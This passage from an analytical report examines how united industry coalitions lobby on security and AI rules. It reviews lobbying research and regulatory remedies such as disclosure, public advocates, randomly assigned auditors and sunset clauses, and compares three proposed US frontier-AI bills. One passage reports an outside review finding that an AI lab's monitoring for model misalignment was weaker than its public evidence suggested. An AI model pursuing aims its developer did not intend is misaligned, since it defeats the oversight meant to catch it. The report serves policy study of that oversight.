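| Copyright: no exemptions for testing | Manufacturers and studios gain; researchers lose | Split at first, later no | Yes, and most failed | Company-run bug programmes | Little | Chatbot makers |
| AI safety laws: block or weaken them | Labs and investors gain; possible disaster victims lose | Split | Yes, and several failed | Federal bills that asked little of labs | Little for letters, much for elections | Anthropic, Musk |
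| Orders against Anthropic: lift them | Anthropic and its customers gain; officials lose leverage | Yes on the label, partly on the June order | Label: yes, and the main one held. June order: no | End the contract; a process set in law | Anthropic much, others little | Google, Amazon and OpenAI, as companies |
| Open-weight letter: no early restrictions | Chip, cloud and AI-using firms gain; possible attack victims lose | Few wanted a ban, some wanted tests | Partly; the main claim is untested | Public money and narrow legal remedies | Almost nothing | Anthropic |
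| Labs' own limits: audits and a slower pace | Large labs may gain; small ones may lose | Yes, but many want more | Mostly no | The proposal is itself a rule | Some delays | Smaller labs; Meta on the pace |

Every group of companies could expect to gain something from its position, so whether customers gain too is a more useful way to tell the cases apart. Phone users also benefited from what Apple was defending, but drivers gained nothing when a carmaker kept a brake flaw secret.

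Members sacrificed little by joining in nearly every case, so this doesn't distinguish the cases either. The exceptions were single companies, such as Apple in Britain or Anthropic against the Pentagon. Most absences had a business explanation. Anthropic's absence in 2024 was more informative because it proposed amendments to a bill that its rivals wanted to stop, which suggested that legislators could fix the bill.

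### Do the good signs go together?

Six of the disputes have gone far enough to judge roughly whether the companies' main factual claims were right. Four groups were mostly right: the opponents of key escrow and weak export encryption, the critics of the 2015 export draft, the firms that wanted a narrow hacking act, and the companies that disputed the Pentagon's sabotage theory. The opponents of the copyright exemptions and of SB 1047 were mostly wrong. It is too early to judge the claims in the disputes over the open-weight letter, the labs' request for limits, and the June order against Fable.

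People without a stake mostly agreed with the four groups that proved right, and were divided over the other two or turned against them. Assigning four "outsiders agreed" labels at random among the six cases would pick out exactly those four groups one time in 15. That is suggestive, but the evidence is weaker than those odds imply, because the same person judges both whether outsiders agreed and which groups were right.

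Outsiders could check the main claims in all six cases, including the two where the claims failed. So being checkable doesn't make a claim likely to be true; it only means that people will eventually find out whether it is. A claim that nobody can test stays unresolved, which is why the undecided cases are mostly the ones with secret or missing evidence.

Outside agreement and checkable claims are also related signs. Blaze's test gave cryptographers a further reason to reject Clipper, and human rights groups opposed the export draft after reading it. Outsiders could read SB 1047 too, but they still disagreed, because much of the argument was about how much risk to accept, which the text couldn't settle.

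In these cases, having a workable alternative was a poor guide to whether a group's objection was sound. Two of the four groups that proved right had one. One proposed a narrow reading of the act, and the other offered to let the Pentagon hire somebody else. The encryption companies proposed key recovery, which had many of the weaknesses of escrow, and the security vendors were behind the campaigners. Of the two groups that were mostly wrong, the manufacturers had a workable alternative, since programmes for reporting bugs do get bugs fixed. An alternative still helps officials decide what to do next.

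The campaigns that made accurate claims were also not always the ones that succeeded. The campaign against SB 1047 won a veto even though several of its claims were false. Anthropic's supporters were right that the company had no secret way into the Pentagon's copies of Claude, but it is still under one of the two labels.

### Larger studies of who wins

Political scientists have examined far more than eight cases, measuring whether lobbyists got what they wanted. None of the studies below assesses whether the lobbyists' arguments were true.

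Scholars in the field have long assumed that unity brings power. Mizruchi's *Power without Efficacy* (2007) traces this assumption to a 1958 essay in which Robert Dahl argued that a powerful group needs both resources and unity. Mark Smith's *American Business and Political Power* (2000) found nearly the opposite for American business. It studied postwar lawmaking using the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents companies of all kinds. Business lost in Congress unless the public was on its side.

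Smith's explanation is that issues which unite business, such as tax rates and air pollution, also get the most media attention and bring out organised opponents. Wilson's (2001) review describes united companies as generally facing well-organised labour unions or public interest groups. Wilson admired the book but thought it relied too heavily on some of its statistics, since public opinion and "pro-business policy" are both hard to measure. Smith also worried about the many technical issues on which business has no serious opposition. Rules on security tools often meet no serious opposition until there is a famous case.

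These united fronts are unusual. Hart (2003) quotes Smith's finding that issues uniting most American businesses "occur only rarely", and adds that most issues concern a few firms or only one. Smith's result may not apply to the coalitions in the table, which are much narrower than American business as a whole. The Senate's defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws seems to fit his pattern, but the veto of SB 1047, which was also famous, does not.

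*Lobbying and Policy Change* used a better sample. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) asked Washington lobbyists which federal issue they had most recently dealt with. Over four years they interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials about 98 issues, with 214 sides and 2,221 leading advocates, and followed each issue for about four years. Policy changed on 41 per cent of the issues. Money hardly predicted who won. In the first two years, the correlations between measures of a group's resources and its success ranged from −0.04 to +0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Defending the existing policy was among the best single predictors of success.

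One of their cases shows that a united coalition can still fail. In 1999 nearly 100 groups, from telephone companies to consumer organisations, set out to abolish a 3 per cent tax on phone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. Nobody organised against them, and the House passed the bill with two votes against. The Senate had other priorities that year. By the next session the budget surplus had gone, and the proposal died in committee, though nobody had refuted the coalition's argument.

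In Europe the advantage of defending the existing policy seems to disappear. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, interviewed European Commission officials about 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010. They identified 112 disputed issues and 1,043 positions taken by companies and other groups, and placed each position on a scale from 0 to 100. They then scored how much closer the final law came to what a group wanted than having no new law would have:

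success = distance from the group's position to the old policy − distance from its position to the outcome

In a dispute over tyre noise, manufacturers wanted to keep the old limits, placed at 0 on a scale, and environmental groups wanted the strictest, placed at 100. The outcome was about 75. A group's score is how much closer the outcome was to its position than the old limits were, so the manufacturers scored about −75 and the environmental groups about +75. Across all the issues, 65 per cent of citizen groups and 39 per cent of business groups won, counting a gain of more than five points as a win. Business groups scored about +10 on average on issues with little conflict between groups and −9 on issues with a lot.

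The American and European results conflict less than they seem to. Baumgartner and colleagues counted whatever lobbyists were working on, including ideas that went nowhere, so defenders of existing policy won many easy victories. Dür and colleagues counted only proposals from the Commission, which tends to put forward what it expects to pass, so their sample would miss any proposal that companies had killed in advance. The same three researchers acknowledge this objection in a later conference paper, *From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services*. In their book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, they reach the milder conclusion that business is no more influential than other interests.

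### Does it help to have unlikely allies?

Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, studied 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Coalitions that mixed different kinds of interests, such as companies and non-profit groups, succeeded more often than uniform ones on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but less often on issues that attracted few. Junk's explanation is that politicians fear a backlash when many people are watching, and that members of a mixed coalition tolerate each other more easily under pressure.

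American agencies also seem to respond to mixed support. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined comments that organisations had signed jointly on nearly 350 federal rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions with varied members, but not those of coalitions dominated by business. According to *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions* (Dodyk, 2024), Nelson and Yackee (2012) found that coalitions influence federal rules when their members agree and some can supply technical information. Haeder and Yackee (2015) expected agreement to help during the White House budget office's later review of draft rules too. Their study of more than 1,500 regulations, *Influence and the Administrative Process*, found that lobbying during the review was associated with changes to the text.

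A mixed coalition is often better evidence than a uniform one, since some of its members may have no money at stake. Dwidar found that agencies partly reward mixed coalitions, but Junk found that politicians gave them no advantage on quiet issues, where few outsiders check anything. The two studies cover different countries and different stages of policymaking, so either result could hold for security tools. Neither study helps an official judge whether a particular non-profit group joined because it had examined the evidence or because a member company funds it.

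### Cases that became famous

Baumgartner and colleagues drew a random sample because they thought much writing on lobbying relied on "captivating examples" that were not typical. The eight disputes are open to the same criticism, because each produced court filings, hearings or open letters, and most had a villain or a victim whom newspapers could describe.

In the random sample, 16 of the 98 issues had only one side. In a one-sided dispute over a security tool, the companies would object, officials would change the draft, and no one like Blaze or Moussouris would say whether the objection was true. The private lobbying that shortened the government's proposed testing period in 2026 is known only because the order was already famous. Less famous cases probably offer less outside agreement and fewer checkable claims, so the questions that worked best in the table may often have no answer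 in those cases.

The researchers expected their random sample to undercount disputes that only agencies or courts handled, because they began with lobbyists who mostly dealt with Congress. Agencies or courts made the main decisions on the export draft, the copyright exemptions, *Van Buren* and the Pentagon's label. Learning how often united companies are right about security tools would require drawing joint filings at random from agency records and judging the claims without knowing the outcome, which nobody seems to have done.

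### Judging with hindsight

People who know how a dispute ended tend to think the ending was obvious, so the verdicts in the table are more reliable where the evidence was available at the time. Anyone could have read Blaze's paper in 1994, the export draft in 2015 or the final text of SB 1047 before the veto. But the best proof that weak export encryption would endanger Americans came long after the controls had ended, so an official in 1995 could judge that warning only by the argument for it.

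Forecasts are harder to check, because when a coalition wins, its prediction goes untested, as happened with the export draft and SB 1047. The copyright dispute is the closest to a fair test, since the companies lost and little of what they forecast happened. One case is too few to show that such forecasts are usually exaggerated, but it is the only one in which the companies had to live with the measure they had opposed for ten years.

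The harm done by a coalition's victory can be just as hard to see, as with crimes the police can't solve because of encryption, and this biases assessments in the companies' favour.

### A bad rule and no rule

A coalition can be right that a rule is defective but wrong that officials should drop it. The security vendors were right about the 2015 export draft, but they also argued that workable exceptions were impossible, and the United States later wrote some. The companies were right about key escrow, but how to handle phones that police have already seized is still an open question. The critics of SB 1047 had a fair point about open models, yet California and New York have since passed narrower laws that the labs can accept.

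A hypothetical example shows how easily the two claims can be confused. Suppose a draft rule would prevent $500 million of harm and cost companies $800 million. The companies can truthfully say that it does more harm than good. If redrafting would cut the cost to $200 million and still prevent the same harm, the public would gain $300 million from the redrafted rule and nothing from dropping it. Having no rule would save the companies that $200 million, so they have little reason to mention that the rule could be redrafted.

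This is why a verdict of "right" in the table applies only to the companies' claims about a particular text. Some of them never claimed more. Microsoft and the trade groups argued that the Pentagon had used the wrong law to stop buying Claude, not that it had to buy Claude. The signers of the open-weight letter came closer to arguing against any restriction, but the strongest point on their side, that a ban can't recall models people have downloaded, is no argument against testing a model before its release.

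### What is different about AI labs

A determined outsider could take apart the products that software vendors sold in the 1990s, but an AI lab's most important evidence concerns unreleased models that only the lab can run. The difference is one of degree, since outsiders can test any public model, and anyone with enough computing power can test an open one. In the Clipper fight, too, one side held the evidence, because the government kept the cipher secret. But in late 2026 the labs hold the evidence both for the danger and for the remedy they propose.

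Dodyk's paper suggests that joint lobbying can make this worse. In his mathematical model, two groups want officials to adopt a policy, and each can pay to test whether the policy is any good. If they lobby separately for rival versions, and one favourable result is enough to persuade officials, competition pushes each group to reveal its result. If they form a coalition, they can agree to hide a bad result. Officials can't treat silence as a bad sign, because they don't know whether anyone ran the test.

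Dodyk's diagrams illustrate the size of the effect. A policy has a 25 per cent chance of being good, and one favourable test raises that to 60 per cent. Suppose the allies run two tests and show only one favourable result, if they get any. The chance that the policy is good is then 51 per cent, or 33 per cent if the hidden test came out badly. An official who takes the result at face value will assume 60 per cent, which is too high in both cases.

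No one has tested the model on AI labs, and it leaves out much, including employees who disclose information. It also assumes that the groups can commit to one position, which Meta and Anthropic have not done on the pace of development. Still, it points to a risk in the regular meetings where the labs are to set standards together. Labs have less reason to publish each other's failures when they agree on a common test than when they compete to show whose model is safer.

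The harms under discussion are also larger. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year, and companies persuade officials that it would cut the yearly chance of a disaster by one percentage point instead of twelve. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the rule's yearly benefit falls from $1.2 billion to $100 million, and the rule is no longer worth having. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the benefit is still $10 billion a year. So the companies' objection, even when true, justifies dropping the rule only in the first case.

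That reasoning works only if somebody can estimate the chance of harm, and nobody has a reliable way to do that for an AI catastrophe. Without an estimate, a large enough imagined harm would justify almost any rule, including one that mainly protects the labs that wrote it. Governments have made dire predictions about security tools before. In the 1990s police expected strong encryption to cripple their wiretaps, but Blaze later found that it had not.

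## What regulators can do when an industry speaks with one voice

A regulator who gets a joint letter from every large AI lab has two problems. The signers know more about their models than anyone in government, and the people who would disagree may have no lobbyist. Governments have faced both problems before, mostly with power companies, insurers, banks and factories, with mixed results.

### How companies reach officials

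For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a RAND-linked study, Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how companies might capture American AI policy. Fifteen pointed to agenda-setting, or steering officials' attention towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the industry's influence over academics, and nine its control of information. The interviews record the experts' suspicions, so they can't show how often any of this worked.

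*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined one route to regulators, the written comments that anyone may send to a federal agency. The study extracted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Companies were therefore not overwhelming officials with research, at least in these comments. But the number of citations is little guide to their quality, and one unpublished test result from a lab could matter more than fifty footnotes.

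### Comments, and who paid for them

An American agency that proposes a rule must normally publish it, invite comments and consider them. This process worked for the 2015 export draft, when independent researchers and human rights groups confirmed the companies' main objection. But the number of comments is a poor measure of public opinion. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on repealing its rules for broadband companies. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 8.5 million submitted by a campaign that the broadband industry funded.

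Agencies can ask commenters to disclose who funded and drafted their submissions. Two filings written by one law firm, such as the briefs from Microsoft and a trade association supporting Anthropic, then look more like a single opinion. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration asked for this disclosure in 2013, when it proposed limits on silica dust, but answering was voluntary.

Disclosure also has to cover private conversations. For most pending rules, the FCC requires people who lobby it privately to file a summary of what they said. A similar duty would have let outsiders judge the argument that cut the government's proposed testing period for AI models from 90 days to 30.

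### Paying someone to disagree

Most American states pay a public advocate to argue for customers when a utility asks to raise its prices. The advocate has lawyers and accountants, and can demand the company's records and appeal the regulator's decision. Stephen Littlechild, a former British electricity regulator, studied Florida's advocate and found that the settlements it negotiated with utilities accounted for roughly three-quarters of the value of the state's rate cuts over about 25 years. Texas has a similar office for insurance. In California, members of the public can challenge an insurer's proposed prices and recover their costs if they make a substantial contribution.

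The idea has had less success in Washington. In 1978 the House rejected a proposal for a federal consumer advocate by 227 votes to 189, after businesses campaigned together against it. Congress authorised an office that year to help the public take part in federal energy cases, but it didn't open until 2021.

A utility advocate can usually argue for a lower price. An AI advocate would have a harder job, because some members of the public want cheap, capable models soon and others fear what those models will do. The law would have to name a narrower client, such as the people a serious accident would injure. A fixed levy on the labs could pay for the office, so it would not have to ask a legislature the labs lobby for money each year.

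In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups a formal role in regulation, which they called tripartism. A group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and be able to sue if the regulator did not enforce the law. Groups would compete for the role, so one that grew too friendly with the industry could lose it.

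Companies have most reason to fear an outside group's power to sue them. In New South Wales, unions could once prosecute employers for safety offences, and the bank workers' union used this power against banks whose staff had suffered armed robberies. The state later narrowed the right. Outsiders had a weaker role in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, finished in July 2025. Hundreds of them could comment on drafts, but the model makers also had their own workshops with the people writing the code, and campaigners complained that this gave the companies better access.

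### Testers who have their own facts

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, warns that officials who lack expertise tend to turn to the dominant companies for help. The American aviation regulator went further and let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators found that Boeing had not fully explained to the regulator how a flight-control system worked.

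CAISI, the government's AI testing institute, could test Kimi K3 without relying on its maker's account. Testing every new closed model would need far more staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an annotated version of one proposed framework, notes that mandatory testing is binding only to the extent that CAISI can carry it out. It adds that, with about five frontier labs to cover, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

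Private testers can still find things that a company's own account leaves out. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report runs to 186 pages and covers three dangers. One is "misalignment in high-stakes settings", meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend where it could do great damage. Anthropic claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. METR reviewed the misalignment section in October.

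METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

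A regulator who relied on Anthropic's conclusion would have been right about July but would have had a poor idea of whether the conclusion would hold for a more capable model. The access was voluntary, however, and readers have to trust METR because they cannot see the withheld examples. METR (2026) reduced that problem in its review of an earlier Anthropic report by publishing the original and updated versions with an appendix on the differences. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. Rivals that all submit to the same outside assessment can't easily agree among themselves which results to leave out.

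Who chooses and pays the tester matters a great deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for soot and dust, when 59 per cent actually did. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment there in which a central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, officials assigned them to factories at random, and other technicians rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories cut their pollution.

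Good evidence therefore supports Anthropic's proposal to assign assessors at random. The White House has chosen a different approach for now. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a government body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Protected researchers and rules that expire

Outside researchers may find problems that neither the company nor the official tester looked for, if the company can't shut them out. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising, citing its privacy obligations to the Federal Trade Commission. The commission replied that those obligations did not prevent such research. Voluntary safe harbours let the company decide whether to shut researchers out. A law could forbid labs from suing or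 suspending researchers who meet published conditions, and let an outside body decide who qualifies. The European Union has moved in this direction for social media by giving vetted researchers a legal right to request data from the largest platforms.

Regulators can draft a rule narrowly to take away a coalition's easiest valid objection. The 2015 export draft would have met much less resistance if it had exempted bug reports from the start. Regulators can also give a rule an expiry date, which forces officials to ask whether it worked. A June 2026 forerunner of one of the bills now before Congress had a three-year sunset clause, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

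Expiry dates also have a weakness, because the best-organised party turns up for every renewal. Since the 1970s many American states have reviewed whether each licensed occupation still needs a licence. Thornton and Timmons (2015) could find only eight occupations that had lost the requirement in 40 years. The number was small partly because licence holders lobbied to keep it. A safer design would require officials to publish specified evidence well before the expiry date, as the Copyright Office's three-year cycle does to some extent.

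### The three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI. Representative Lori Trahan had revised her FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had written a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican backer. Hashim and colleagues say each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

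| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the labs |
| Control over models | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | No release without approval | Binding standards, power to block, possible limits on the pace of development |
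| Best guard against capture | Few barriers to new firms | An official must answer for each release | Officials gather their own facts |
| Main opening for capture | Labs' own plans may become the standard | Approval may shut out new firms | Evaluators may grow close to their hosts |

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which is probably the most useful protection they share. An industry that captured the federal regulator would still have to deal with California and New York. The consumer group Public Knowledge objected that the June draft would displace too much state law, and Rep. Lori Trahan's office credits that criticism for the narrower wording in the July bill. Sponsors like to appear responsive, but the wording did become narrower.

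Verification organisations would do the testing under two of the bills, so the Gujarat result applies to them directly. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes this model, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" (Capitol Releases). Competition makes verifiers faster and cheaper, but if labs choose among them, it also rewards those that ask fewer questions. The July version of the FRONTIER Act partly addressed this problem through a yearly report by Congress's auditors on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Assigning verifiers to labs at random would do more to address it.

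The MONITOR Act's licences could keep newcomers out, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did with airlines. Exempting small developers or publicly funding their tests would reduce this risk. Schiff wrote in September that he was glad the biggest AI companies "are clamoring for regulation" (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*), but their enthusiasm is a reason to read the licence conditions carefully.

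The SAFE AI Act draft does the most to free officials from dependence on the labs, but embedded staff can become too deferential to the companies they oversee. David Beim found this among examiners working inside banks when he reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision, at its request, after the 2008 financial crisis. Rotating evaluators between labs and restricting their later employment at the labs would help.

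The draft would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, so an injured person could sue even if the regulator had been captured. Its worst feature is the 18-month wait before most measures take effect. Labs could spend that time advising on the details and then, if the standards were late, ask for a delay, as European companies did.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator would invite capture, and prefers private governance. That concern is fair, but private bodies that need the labs' business can be captured too, usually with less public record.

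### What rivals may lawfully agree

Antitrust law won't stop companies from writing a misleading joint letter. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after Supreme Court cases of 1961 and 1965, lets competitors lobby together. In the first case, railways disguised their publicity against truckers as the work of independent groups, and the Court still found no antitrust violation. It reasoned that antitrust law governs business activity, not political activity such as petitioning the government.

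The protection has limits that matter to AI labs. It does not cover a sham, such as a baseless lawsuit filed only to burden a competitor. In 1988 the Court denied it to a steel conduit maker that had packed a private standards body's meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit, even though many governments routinely adopted that body's code. Labs that meet to write safety standards, as they promised in the White House accord, could also lose protection if they voted for a test that shut out open models. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers who had jointly refused work from a city government until it raised their fees. By that logic, labs could not jointly withhold their models until Congress passed a law.

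Joint safety commitments have no such protection, and the precedents on them are mixed. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting it. In 2019 the department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to pollute less than federal rules required, but it dropped the investigation within months.

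Companies can ask the department for its view before they act. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives those who follow them an antitrust defence. Washington used such agreements for medical supplies in 2020. That route suits a common testing standard better than the private pact in the subscribers' lawsuit, because officials attend the meetings and keep records.

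### One letter, step by step

Suppose the Commerce Department proposes 60 days of outside testing before the release of any frontier model. Six labs jointly reply that the delay would hold up urgent security fixes and cost the industry $5 billion a year. They suggest that companies certify their own models after ten days. (All the figures here are invented.)

The department publishes the letter and asks who drafted it, who paid, and which officials the signers have met. One law firm wrote it for all six labs, so the department treats it as one submission. It then asks each lab separately how many of last year's releases contained an urgent fix and on what day of testing staff found each serious problem, with a reminder that lying to a federal agency is a crime. Five labs answer, reporting urgent fixes in 4 of their 50 releases. The sixth says it keeps no such records. Officials know it runs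 these tests, so they assume its answers would not have helped its case.

Next, government testers repeat the work on models already on sale. They find nine of the ten serious problems within 25 days and the last on day 55. Ten days is too short, but the second month adds little. The public advocate and the outside groups see the same results, and a biologist working with one of the groups notices that the last problem involved help with making a virus, which takes longer to test. Independent researchers, protected from suspension, report another problem that the official tests missed. A startup that did not sign the letter says it could accept the wait but not the testers' fee.

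Nobody can reproduce the $5 billion figure, so the department gives it no weight. The final rule sets 30 days for most tests and up to 60 for biological ones. Labs may release urgent security fixes at once and test them afterwards. The government assigns the testers and pays for small firms' tests. The rule expires after three years. Six months before it expires, the department must publish what the tests caught and how long they delayed each release.

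If the six labs had instead *asked* for the 60 days, officials should have begun with the startup.
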